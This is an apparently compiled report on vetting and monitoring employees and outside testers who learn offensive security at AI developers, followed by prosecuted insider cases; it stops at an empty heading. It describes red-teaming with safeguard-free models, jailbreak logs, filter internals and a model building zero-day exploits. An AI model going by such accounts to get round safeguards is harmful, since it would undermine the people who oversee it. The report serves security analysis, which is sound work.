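# Vetting and monitoring people who learn offensive security at AI developers

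## Who learns offensive security at an AI developer, and what do they come to know?

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, pay people to attack their products. Some of these people try to make a model help with requests it should refuse. Others measure how well a model can break into computers, or probe the company's networks before an outsider does. They are all red-teamers, which means that the owner of an AI model or other system has authorised them to attack it to find its weaknesses. Their offensive-security knowledge covers breaking into computer systems and the newer skill of defeating a model's safeguards, which are the trained refusals, automated filters and account checks that limit what the model will do for a user.

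Defenders, criminals and spies all need this knowledge. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which the same request to a model, to find vulnerabilities in a piece of code, could come from someone who plans to fix the code or someone who plans to attack it. An employer of red-teamers faces the same ambiguity with its own staff. It cannot withhold attack tools from people whose job is to use them, so it has to choose its staff carefully and monitor how they work.

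Choosing them involves vetting, which means checking a person's identity, history, ties and reliability before granting access, and repeating the checks later. Governments add a formal decision, the security clearance, that a person may see classified information. Some also run continuous vetting, in which automated checks of records replace reviews held years apart. Monitoring means recording and reviewing what a person does with the access they have. Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer, in RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary for the British defence think tank, class vetting as a "pre-trust" measure and continuous monitoring as an "in-trust" one. (AI developers also speak of monitoring a model, by which they mean automated checks on the model's own behaviour.)

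Vetting and monitoring both exist because of insiders, people with legitimate access who use it, or may use it, for unauthorised ends. Defection means turning access or knowledge against those who granted it, by theft, sale, crime or service to a rival state. Moving to a competitor and lawful whistleblowing do not count as defection.

AI developers publish little about how they vet or monitor anyone, and most of the evidence on vetting and monitoring comes from defence contractors, intelligence agencies and security firms. Developers publish more about who does the testing and what the testers receive. This information appears in job advertisements, announcements of testing partnerships and system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks that developers issue when they release the model.

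### Staff

Anthropic's in-house attackers belong to a group that stress-tests AI systems to learn the full extent of what they can do, according to the company's *Frontier Red Team* page. In a job advertisement, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, Anthropic says its cyber specialists design experiments that draw out a model's ability to operate in cyberspace without human help, build tools that models use to find and repair flaws, and stage contests between AI attackers and AI defenders. The job pays $320,000 to $850,000 a year.

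The results of such experiments can themselves be dangerous. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), company experts supervised Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026, while it looked for unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the kernel, or core, of an operating system. The experts monitored safety and validated the results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working exploit for the browser, meaning code or a technique that uses a flaw to gain unauthorised control. The test copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the public version. It needed less than 12 hours for the operating system. Flaws like these, which the software's maker does not yet know about, are called zero-days. OpenAI promptly reported them to the makers,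 but until the flaws were fixed, the people who had supervised the test knew a working way into software that the public was still using.

Staff who build and test safeguards learn where the filters are weak. Much of OpenAI's internal red-teaming of Astra drew on the model's chain of thought (its written-out reasoning) and on the company's internal safeguard policies. Outside users see neither, and OpenAI writes that this access gave its testers a significant advantage in finding weaknesses. OpenAI also published a summary of its internal Safeguards Report but withheld the rest, including information that might be useful to attackers. Employees who write or read the full report learn that information as part of their normal work.

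Other staff learn similar things without being called red-teamers. Anthropic has advertised for engineers on a Cybersecurity RL (reinforcement learning, or training by reward) team to make its models better at writing secure code and fixing vulnerabilities. Security engineers protect the company's networks and its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer. OpenAI mentions an Insider Risk programme and dedicated detections for weight theft. The engineers who run such systems presumably know what sets off an alarm and what does not.

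How far knowledge spreads beyond these teams depends on which files a company lets other employees open. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told reporters that anyone with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. OpenAI replied that its most sensitive projects sit in separate systems with restricted access and that the shared code store does not hold the model weights, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. The sources are unnamed and the reply is the company's own, but the accounts are compatible. An ordinary engineer could have learned a good deal about how a project worked without being able to copy the model.

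### Outsiders

Developers also give models to outsiders, often before release and with safeguards reduced or removed. A refusal hides what a model could have done, so testers measuring ability need a version that does not refuse, which developers call a "helpful-only" model. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, received a helpful-only version of Astra. Irregular, a security firm, used Astra to attack real software and hardware and found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Irregular is reporting those flaws to the makers itself, so its staff also know about them for a time. Four private red-teaming firms attacked Astra's safeguards through a testing interface that revealed blocking decisions at different stages of the system, which ordinary customers do not see.

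Government testers have probably received the most. The main ones are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company lists what it gave them:

- models at every level of protection, from none to full;
- prototypes of safeguards not yet in use;
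- details of how the safeguards fit together, with a record of known vulnerabilities;
- the specific requests that its policies prohibit;
- direct access to the scores that its filters assign.

Other developers do this too. Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by its parent agency, NIST. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has acknowledged receiving non-public tooling and safeguard details from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The developer still decides who gets access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic gave AISI no access to Mythos 5.1 before its September launch, although AISI had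 tested earlier Anthropic models and tested Astra around the same time.

Independent researchers come in by invitation or through bug bounties, which are public programmes that pay for reports of weaknesses. In a November 2026 post that Mediafax reproduced, OpenAI raised its top reward to $172,000, including bonuses, and invited researchers from a firm named Cathedral Systems to challenge its defences alongside its own teams. OpenAI also runs Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. In OpenAI's tests, switching from ordinary safeguards to Daybreak Blue access raised the share of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real, that Astra completed from 2.4 percent to 92 percent. The programme lifts only some limits, since Astra with this access fully completed just 3.5 percent of a separate set of advanced cybersecurity requests.

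### Where the skill comes from

AI developers publish very little about formal courses in offensive security, and it is unclear whether any of them runs one. Anthropic's advertisement for cyber red-teamers mentions no course. The company seeks people who already have deep expertise in cybersecurity and are comfortable with sensitive projects that require "discretion and integrity", and it counts experience of exploit development as an advantage. Security departments also hire people who are already skilled. Former intelligence officers have been moving to AI firms, mostly for salaries between US$200,000 and US$500,000, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*.

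Journalists have also described defensive training for staff at AI developers. OpenAI warns employees about strangers who may befriend, pay or seduce them to obtain company secrets, and staff at Anthropic and Google have had similar warnings, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. Employees learn to recognise these approaches and keep quiet, but they don't learn how to break into computers.

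Newcomers don't arrive knowing a company's safeguards, so they learn about them through practice. OpenAI writes that its outside red-teaming firms have worked on several launches, which lets testers become familiar with its policies, evaluation criteria and safeguard systems and refine their methods of attack. Anthropic similarly reports that long collaboration let its government testers build deep expertise and find more complex weaknesses. Because this learning has no set curriculum or start date, an employer that wants to vet people before they learn has to do so before they first use the restricted systems.

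### Access, artefacts and skill

A tester gains access, skill, and artefacts such as exploits, test results or model weights. When the tester leaves, the employer can withdraw the access, but the tester may have copied the artefacts, and nobody can take back the skill.

Petra already knows how to find flaws in browsers when she joins an AI developer. Over a year, she uses an unreleased model with its safeguards off, helps discover two browser zero-days, keeps a log of 300 requests that got past the filters, and reads the internal description of how those filters work together. She then resigns on good terms.

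That afternoon, the employer closes her accounts, cancels her keys and takes back the laptop, so she can no longer reach the unprotected model.

The artefacts are harder to deal with because the employer cannot establish that she kept nothing on her own device. It can delete the copies it knows about, and its logs may show what she downloaded. It can also make most of the remaining copies useless. Once the browser's maker has repaired both flaws and users have installed the update, the exploits stop working on their machines. Once engineers have strengthened the filters against the 300 requests, the log of those requests is of little use. OpenAI routinely does a version of this. For example, before releasing Astra, it re-ran known jailbreaks (attacks that get a model past its safeguards) to confirm that the defences still held.

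Some artefacts keep their value for longer. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench is an internal test of 22 hacking challenges. All but one of the vulnerabilities it uses were zero-days when OpenAI published the results, so the company withheld the names of the affected software. A copy of the test would have given an attacker a list of vulnerabilities to exploit. Stolen model weights are worse still, because the developer cannot repair or recall a copy that runs on someone else's machines.

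Petra keeps her skills and knowledge when she leaves. Her employer can limit what she may do with that knowledge through a confidentiality agreement, and can make some of it out of date by changing its defences. When government testers found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of request, Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching the single hole, and anyone who had studied the old design lost some of their advantage. But a company is unlikely to rebuild its defences every time a tester resigns. Even if it did, Petra would keep her eye for browser flaws and her general sense of where filters tend to fail, which are also skills her next employer will lawfully pay for.

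### Why the stakes rose in 2026

OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026), on 1 September 2026, that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity on its Preparedness Framework, a scale of dangerous capabilities. It had put no earlier model at that level, and had first treated a model as High, the level below, in February. A model is Critical if it can find zero-days at all levels of severity and develop working exploits for them in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from beginning to end, given only a general goal. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, stressed to reporters that no person has to guide each step, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

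The designation is OpenAI's judgement, and outside evidence only partly supports it. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in one of its test suites, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the firm saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI suspects that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test, is inflated, because the model's training data may have included the old vulnerabilities it tests. The browser and operating-system trials are stronger evidence, though OpenAI ran and judged them itself.

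Even on a cautious reading, such a model changes which employees pose a risk. A dishonest employee who wanted to break into a well-protected system used to need hacking skill or a skilled accomplice. Access to a copy of Astra without safeguards would provide much of that skill. Vetting only the trained hackers would then miss people who could not write an exploit themselves but can run the model without its filters. Knowing how to defeat the safeguards also becomes more valuable, since a working jailbreak may give its user a large part of the model's capabilities.

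OpenAI counts trusted people among the risks in its own analysis, which lists stolen accounts and use outside an approved scope. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company now encrypts saved copies of its model Astra, isolates the model more strictly and monitors everything it does in internal use.

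## What have trained security insiders done when they turned?

Defence contractors, security firms and intelligence agencies employed people with offensive-security knowledge long before AI developers did, and some of those people turned against their employers. The three cases below come from a US defence contractor, two private firms that help victims of cybercrime, and the CIA. All three reached US criminal courts, so plea agreements, sentencing papers and trial evidence describe them in unusual detail.

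### Peter Williams and the Russian broker

According to Uren's *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (2025), Peter Williams, an Australian, worked from around 2007 to the mid-2010s for his country's signals-intelligence agency, which intercepts communications and breaks into foreign networks. *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, by the journalist Kim Zetter in Zero Day, traces his career using court filings and other records. At the agency, his team searched security products for hidden flaws before the government trusted them on classified networks. In 2016 he joined a company that sold hacking tools to governments. L3Harris, a US defence contractor, bought that company and another like it in 2018 and merged them into a subsidiary called Trenchant, which sells exploits only to the US government and selected allies.

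Williams used a false name in April 2022 to approach Operation Zero, a Russian broker that buys exploits and resells them, by its own account only to customers outside NATO. Prosecutors say he chose it because it paid the most. Over the next three years he copied eight exploit components from Trenchant's secure network and sold each under a separate written contract. The first contract was for $240,000. In December 2023 he signed one for $2 million, in line with prices the broker had advertised that September, and in June 2025 he sold the last component for $500,000. The contracts were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, of which he received $1.3 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

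Operation Zero was paying Williams for his skill as well as the stolen code. In its contracts, it promised him more money if he updated the exploits to keep working after the software's makers fixed the flaws. In one contract he agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. He may have written some of what he stole. According to Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), he admitted to the FBI that he had recognised code "he wrote and sold" in use by a South Korean broker. By then he knew that his buyer was probably passing the tools on, but he sold at least one more tool.

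Trenchant promoted Williams to general manager in October 2024. That month the FBI told the company that a foreign broker had some of its code, and Trenchant had Williams oversee the employee investigating the leak. The inquiry concluded that nobody had compromised the secure network, except for a former employee who had improperly connected an isolated device to the internet. In February 2025 Williams told a developer on a video call that the company suspected him of working for another firm and was suspending him. Trenchant then fired him. Colleagues told the developer that the company suspected him of stealing exploits for the Chrome browser, but he told the news site TechCrunch that he worked only on iPhones and had no access to Chrome exploits. Prosecutors say Williams stood by while the developer took the blame for what Williams had done. The court documents do not establish whether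 Williams intended to frame him.

Trenchant's monitoring could not easily have caught Williams, the company's general manager. He had "super user" access to the secure network, which let him see everyone's activity and the logs that recorded it. He also oversaw the person who would have had to ask about his records.

The FBI ran a separate investigation that Williams did not control. Agents interviewed him on 2 July 2025, days after he had delivered the last component, and he offered them a theory of how an insider might have taken the code. At a second interview on 6 August, they showed him his contracts and payment receipts, and he confessed. He pleaded guilty that October to two counts of theft of trade secrets. On 24 February 2026, Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced him to 87 months in prison, less than the nine years prosecutors had asked for.

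In a letter to the court, Williams described anxiety, burnout, years of depression and financial difficulties, though he acknowledged that depression and burnout had not caused his crimes. He said the first symptoms appeared in early 2020. His wife wrote that he had ignored her suggestions to step back from his responsibilities, and his brother described the pressure on Williams as the family's only earner. Prosecutors answered that he had earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant between 2022 and 2025, including more than $775,000 in 2024. They argued that any money troubles came from his luxury spending, which included more than $700,000 on holidays.

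Both accounts may be true, since a man on a very large salary can still spend more than he earns. In June 2025 Williams put $300,000 down on a $1.5 million house in Washington, and a colleague who knew roughly what he earned would have had little reason to wonder where the money came from. The same would be true of a highly paid red-teamer at an AI developer, because unexplained wealth is harder to spot in people with high salaries.

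It is harder to establish how much harm the sale caused than that it happened. Williams admitted in his plea agreement that he had cost his employer $35 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. That figure seems to come from Williams, who told agents that two of the eight tools alone were worth about that much. Prosecutors asked for $35 million in restitution. In May 2026 the court ordered $10 million for Trenchant and its parent, on top of an earlier $1.3 million, Zero Day reported. The companies submitted their evidence of damage under seal, so outsiders cannot check the $35 million or the $10 million figure.

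Outsiders also don't know how the tools were used after the sale. The US Treasury says that Operation Zero sold them to at least one unauthorised user. Williams's lawyer argued that the tools were commercial products, not classified government tools, and that his client had picked the ones he thought least likely to cause harm. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) reported in *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* that Russian government hackers and Chinese cybercriminals had used iPhone-hacking tools that L3Harris had probably built. But court records don't specify what Williams sold, so any link between his sales and those attacks is a guess.

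The US government sanctioned Operation Zero and its owner on the day of the sentencing. According to The Hacker News' *Defense Contractor Employee Jailed for Selling 8 Zero-Days to Russian Broker* (2026), the Treasury said the two had also tried to develop ways to extract the personal data people upload to AI applications such as large language models. These buyers of stolen exploits were therefore already interested in AI products.

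Uren judges the affair almost as serious as a leak from an intelligence agency. He notes that L3Harris, as a defence contractor, would already have had fairly strict security procedures, and he expected governments to press for better personnel security rather than stop buying from such firms.

### The negotiators who joined BlackCat

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Companies hit by it often hire incident responders, who investigate and repair the damage, and negotiators, who bargain with the attackers. These specialists need to know how criminals work, and their clients have to tell them a great deal.

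Angelo Martino was a negotiator at DigitalMint, a firm that helps victims negotiate and pay ransoms. From April 2023 he also secretly worked for BlackCat (ALPHV), a criminal group that paid him for information about five of his clients, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. He told the group how those clients planned to negotiate and how much their insurance would cover.

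Such information is valuable to attackers because victims may understate what they can pay. A victim who can pay $15 million may claim to have only $3 million, and an attacker who cannot check may settle for less than the maximum, but one who has seen the insurance policy has no reason to. During talks on behalf of a hospitality company in September 2023, Martino told a BlackCat member that the insurer was approving only small amounts. He advised the group to "keep denying our offers" until he found out the most the client would pay. The company paid about $16.48 million.

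American Banker's *Ransomware victims got played by their own negotiators* lists the other payments from the same court filing: $26.79 million from a non-profit, $25.66 million from a financial services firm, $6.1 million from a retailer and $213,000 from a medical company. The five ransoms total about $75.25 million. That overstates the harm Martino did, because the victims would probably have paid something even with an honest negotiator, though nobody can say how much.

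Martino also carried out attacks with Kevin Martin, a fellow negotiator at DigitalMint, and Ryan Goldberg, who managed incident response at the security firm Sygnia. BlackCat's administrators lent their software to outside partners for a share of the proceeds, and the three men signed up and agreed to hand over 20 percent. Goldberg broke into victims' networks, Martin stole data and locked the files, and Martino handled the negotiations and laundered the money.

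They attacked several US companies between April and November 2023, but only one paid, about $1.2 million in Bitcoin. After BlackCat's cut, an even split would have left each man roughly $320,000. An assistant attorney general said the men also caused a leak of patient data from a doctor's office, according to The Record's *Cyber incident responders who carried out ransomware attacks given 4-year sentences*.

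The two schemes would have required different defences. Martino abused his access to leak his clients' positions, which took no hacking skill, and DigitalMint could have stopped him by taking him off the cases. For the attacks, the men relied on their professional knowledge and on software that BlackCat supplied, so they would have been just as able to carry out the attacks if an employer had closed their accounts.

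There was also little for pre-hire vetting to find. The Justice Department says that DigitalMint hired Martin after Martino's conspiracy had begun. If Martin was already involved when hired, the firm hired someone who was already committing crimes, and a check for past convictions would not necessarily have revealed it.

Neither employer seems to have caught the men itself. DigitalMint and Sygnia both say they fired them on learning of the federal investigations, and DigitalMint's chief executive says the company fired Martino the day after the Justice Department informed it. Prosecutors did not allege that DigitalMint knew what Martino was doing. When the department announced the sentence, it did not explain what first led the FBI to the group.

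Goldberg fled abroad, and the FBI tracked him through ten countries before his arrest. He and Martin pleaded guilty in December 2025 and received four years each the following spring. Martino pleaded guilty in April 2026, and in July a judge sentenced him to 70 months. Investigators have seized about $10 million of his assets. That is many times his likely share of the one successful attack, so most of the money presumably came from betraying clients.

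Since the case, DigitalMint has required its negotiators to bargain on platforms that log the exchanges for later audit. One of the founders now oversees every negotiation, and the firm gives its negotiators' details to the Department of Homeland Security. The logs cover only the official channel, however, so they would not have recorded the secrets Martino passed through a private one.

### Joshua Schulte and the CIA's hacking tools

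Joshua Schulte wrote software from 2012 to 2016 for the Center for Cyber Intelligence, the CIA unit that breaks into the computers of foreign governments and terrorist organisations. For a time he also administered one of the servers on which his colleagues built their tools. The fullest official account of what followed is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*.

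Schulte's case began with disputes between him and another developer, which led the CIA to move him to another branch in March 2016. The move took him off one of his projects, and in April he used his administrator powers to restore his own control of it. When the agency noticed, his managers warned him and ordered the transfer of administrator powers from the developers to a different division.

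Despite the order, Schulte had kept some access without his managers' knowledge. On the evening of 20 April, after his colleagues had gone home, he used it to copy the unit's entire archive of tools. By 5 May he had sent the archive to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. WikiLeaks began publishing the material, under the name Vault 7, on 7 March 2017 and had released 26 batches by November.

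Prosecutors called the leak revenge for the CIA's response to his security breaches. A court convicted him of it, so it does not count as lawful whistleblowing. He had no evident financial motive. The agency knew about his grievance, having handled the quarrel, discovered the abuse of privileges and given him a formal warning within weeks of the theft. His managers treated the problem as a matter of discipline and of who should hold administrator rights. As far as the trial evidence shows, they did not ask whether an angry man who knew the system should remain near it while they changed those rights.

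In a review completed in October 2017, a CIA task force severely criticized the unit's security practices. Employees shared administrator passwords, and the network didn't prevent people who worked on one tool from accessing the others. The agency had no controls on removable drives, according to FCW's *Lax cybersecurity at CIA unit led to Vault 7 leaks* (2020). The task force wrote that day-to-day security had become "woefully lax". It said the unit had put building weapons ahead of protecting its own systems and had failed to prepare for the possible exposure of its tools, according to The Hill's *Newly unclassified report finds CIA security failures led to massive 2017 breach*.

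The review could not establish how much Schulte took, and estimates range from at least 180 gigabytes to as much as 34 terabytes. The agency did not know because it had not been monitoring what users did on the development network, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CIA Report Slammed Agency's Security as "Woefully Lax"*. This is consistent with the warning Schulte received, because an organisation can notice that someone has changed his own privileges without recording the files he copies.

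The damage is disputed here too. Prosecutors said the leak had cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars and put its personnel at risk, and at trial a former deputy director of the agency called it a "digital Pearl Harbor". Axios' *Ex-CIA hacker who leaked secrets to WikiLeaks gets 40 years in prison* (2024) described the leaks as largely inconsequential, since most of the documents were manuals for old hacking tools. The two judgements concern partly different things, because a manual for an outdated tool may be of little use to a criminal but still help a foreign government work out which past break-ins were the CIA's.

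Schulte kept leaking after his arrest, when he no longer had access to the CIA's systems. He used a smuggled phone in jail to email a reporter classified information about the development network and the number of employees in particular CIA groups. Some of what he knew may have come from the papers that prosecutors had to give him for his defence, but he could also draw on his four years in the unit.

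In February 2024 Judge Jesse Furman sentenced Schulte to 40 years. That sentence covers more than the theft, which limits comparison with Williams's seven years. Juries convicted Schulte at three trials between 2020 and 2023, and his crimes included contempt of court, lying to the FBI and possession of images of child sexual abuse. Agents had found tens of thousands of such images and videos on his home computer. He had collected some of them while he worked for the CIA, and the agency's vetting evidently missed them.

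### The cases side by side

| | Williams | Goldberg, Martin and Martino | Schulte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior vetting | Years in Australian signals intelligence, then a US defence contractor; exact checks unknown | Private employment; checks unknown | CIA employment, which requires a security clearance |
| What they used | Access to take the exploits, the exploits themselves, and skill to keep them working | Martino: access to clients' secrets. All three: attack skills | Administrator access and the stolen archive; later, what he knew |
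| Motive | Money; he also cited depression, burnout and money troubles | Money | Revenge, according to prosecutors |
| Years until discovery | About 2.5 until the employer learned of the loss; 3.3 until the FBI confronted him | Exact date unknown; three at most | About 0.9 |
| How it came out | The FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had its code | A federal investigation; the first lead is unknown | WikiLeaks published the files |
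| Prison sentence | 87 months | 48 months each for Goldberg and Martin; 70 for Martino | 40 years, including unrelated crimes |

The employers learned of their losses from outside sources. The FBI told Trenchant, the Justice Department told DigitalMint, and the CIA found out from a public website. Only the CIA had an earlier warning from its own systems, and it responded by correcting a permission.

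Williams had worked for Trenchant or its predecessor for about six years before he stole anything, and Schulte had worked for the CIA for about four. By their own or the prosecutors' accounts, the strain or grievance that preceded the theft developed during those years, so even a perfect check at hiring would have missed it. To catch it, vetting would have had to be repeated at the right time and look at the right things. Continuous vetting relies mostly on records such as arrests and debts, which may not show a quarrel between two developers or an executive's burnout, and the people most likely to have noticed these were a manager and a spouse.

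Williams and Schulte were both among the people who were supposed to run the protections. At Trenchant, seniority made matters worse. The company trusted Williams, so it gave him the widest view of the network and then authority over the inquiry, and an innocent man may have lost his job as a result. Schulte had narrower powers, but they covered the server he stole from.

### What prosecuted cases cannot show

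None of this shows the base rate, the share of people with such access who defect. Estimating it requires knowing how many people have the access and how many of them defect, and court records contain neither number.

The three cases are consistent with very different rates of insiders turning, and an employer would want very different policies depending on the rate. In a hypothetical example, if 5,000 people had access comparable to that of the five men above, and only those five turned, the rate would be one in 1,000. If 50,000 people had such access, it would be one in 10,000. If nine others went unnoticed for each man who was caught, both rates would be ten times higher.

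The CIA's task force wrote that if someone had stolen the tools for a foreign state and not published them, "we might still be unaware of the loss", according to *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, from the Office of Sen. Ron Wyden. The task force added that this would be true of most of the data on the agency's mission systems. Schulte's theft was discovered because he wanted the world to see what he had taken, and Williams's thefts were discovered after a broker began offering Trenchant's code for sale. A spy who gave the same files to a single government that used them sparingly might have left no evidence.

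Discovery does not always lead to a trial either. An employer may prefer to dismiss someone quietly, because a prosecution would reveal to its customers that it had lost their secrets. A government may hesitate to prosecute for a similar reason. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that the judge in Williams's case closed part of the sentencing hearing so that his former employer and the intelligence agencies could discuss the damage in private. Where a closed hearing would not be enough to protect secrets, prosecutors may never bring charges. People who defect to a country that will not extradite them also avoid trial. The three cases are also all American, and choosing different ones, such as the former US intelligence staff who worked for the United Arab Emirates, would give a different picture of who turns and for whom.

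Accounts of motive also need caution. At sentencing, a defendant has reason to stress his suffering and a prosecutor has reason to stress his greed. Williams and the BlackCat men pleaded guilty, so no jury weighed the rival explanations. Even a true account of one man's motive would not make a useful warning sign, because many exploit developers are exhausted, in debt or furious with a colleague, and almost all of them may be loyal. To learn whether burnout predicts theft, a researcher would have to compare people who stole with similar people who did not, and court cases cover only those who stole.

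The delays in the table probably understate how long defection generally goes undetected. They run from the first offence to its discovery, so they exclude offences that nobody has discovered. For example, the averages would not include a theft from 2016 that has gone unnoticed for ten years.

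## Which insider cases have AI developers had?

The two best-documented insider cases at AI developers are a conviction at Google and a pending prosecution at OpenAI. Companies have also sued over files that employees allegedly took to a competitor. All of these cases are recent and in the United States. They concern recorded conversations, computer infrastructure files and product documents, rather than what a red-teamer learns.

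### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Nine days later the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked for the company since July 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has yet ruled on whether he installed the recorder.

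Alfozan studied at MIT, worked as an engineer at Meta for five years and became a permanent US resident in 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). He was also a venture partner at an investment firm in Riyadh, and he said on a podcast that he had stayed in America to build expertise before going home. These facts are weak evidence about his honesty, since many engineers who work abroad keep business ties at home and plan to return.

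A routine check found the recorder, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report that relays the Financial Times. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it around 28 September. Its contents were encrypted, and the company recovered no files from the memory card. No camera covered the room, so OpenAI installed one. Prosecutors say that on 5 October it filmed Alfozan, who was not authorized to use the room, looking behind the television. Later that day, security staff searched a bag he had left elsewhere in the building and found his identification and a second, similar device, ANI reported. OpenAI fired him on the day of his arrest.

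The rest of the published evidence comes from Alfozan's searches. Prosecutors say he asked an internal productivity tool where executives met and where outside partners would visit. Employees had warned that the company's security was lax. His wife's chatbot account contained questions about building and hiding a recorder. Investigators attribute these questions to him because the account shared several identifiers with his, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. The device is a hobbyist's circuit board that sells for $24. If the allegations are true, the scheme needed no training in offensive security, and a chatbot supplied at least some of the technical help.

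OpenAI says it used its own AI product to trace the device to him. It has not explained how much the AI contributed beyond the camera footage and search records, and it has a commercial reason to credit its product.

Prosecutors have charged the former OpenAI engineer only with using a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. A grand jury indicted him on 27 October for alleged interceptions between about 28 September and 5 October, according to World Journal's *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴*. The government has not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

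The evidence has grown since his arrest. In October prosecutors could show two devices but no recordings. They have since told the court that his personal laptop held more than 160 hours of audio, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government. They also accuse him of photographing a confidential document with the terms of a deal with another company.

Prosecutors say that he recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September, which would mean he started well before 28 September. OpenAI made the discovery itself, unlike Trenchant, DigitalMint and the CIA. But if the prosecutors are right, its check came after weeks of recording rather than after two days.

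### Was a foreign government behind it?

The director of national intelligence and the head of the FBI presented the arrest as a national security matter. In a memo asking the court to keep Alfozan in custody, prosecutors described his frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join an AI initiative in the kingdom. Alfozan replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his shares had vested, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). He held a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, three days after his arrest. His wife and son left on 10 October on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official booked and paid for.

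Prosecutors also say Alfozan repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, about the company's dealings with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI firm, and with the Saudi communications ministry. He was in touch with the minister, who visited San Francisco that September and attended a discussion Alfozan hosted.

Much of this also fits a planned career move. As prosecutors describe the messages, the royal offered Alfozan a job and did not ask for secrets. Alfozan's wife told the FBI that she was moving home for good, but that he meant to return to OpenAI after two months and move permanently later. The searches about Saudi meetings are harder to explain that way, although an ambitious employee might want to know what his company was discussing with a future employer.

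Alfozan's first lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character" and stressed that the charge concerned only recording. He also objected to the attention given to his client's nationality, according to The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026). Alfozan's lawyers later described him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse purpose, and said the government had produced no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence. This defense mostly concerns his motive, so a jury could accept it and still find that he had recorded people illegally.

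In November prosecutors conceded in court that they knew of nothing to show that Alfozan was a spy, a thief of trade secrets or an agent of another country. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October because of the flight risk, ordered his release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Alfozan must wear a GPS monitor, keep a curfew and stay in the district. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

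At the same hearing a prosecutor said that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, and trade-secret material on his computer. This does not necessarily contradict the government's earlier statement, because an engineer can hold confidential files for his work without having stolen them. Further charges remain possible, as prosecutors had said in October.

Prosecutors have not publicly shown that anyone paid Alfozan for information or that a recording reached the Saudi government. By contrast, a US court in 2022 convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said at trial that he had received hundreds of thousands of dollars for private information about the kingdom's critics, Mint reported.

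### Google's chip and data-centre files

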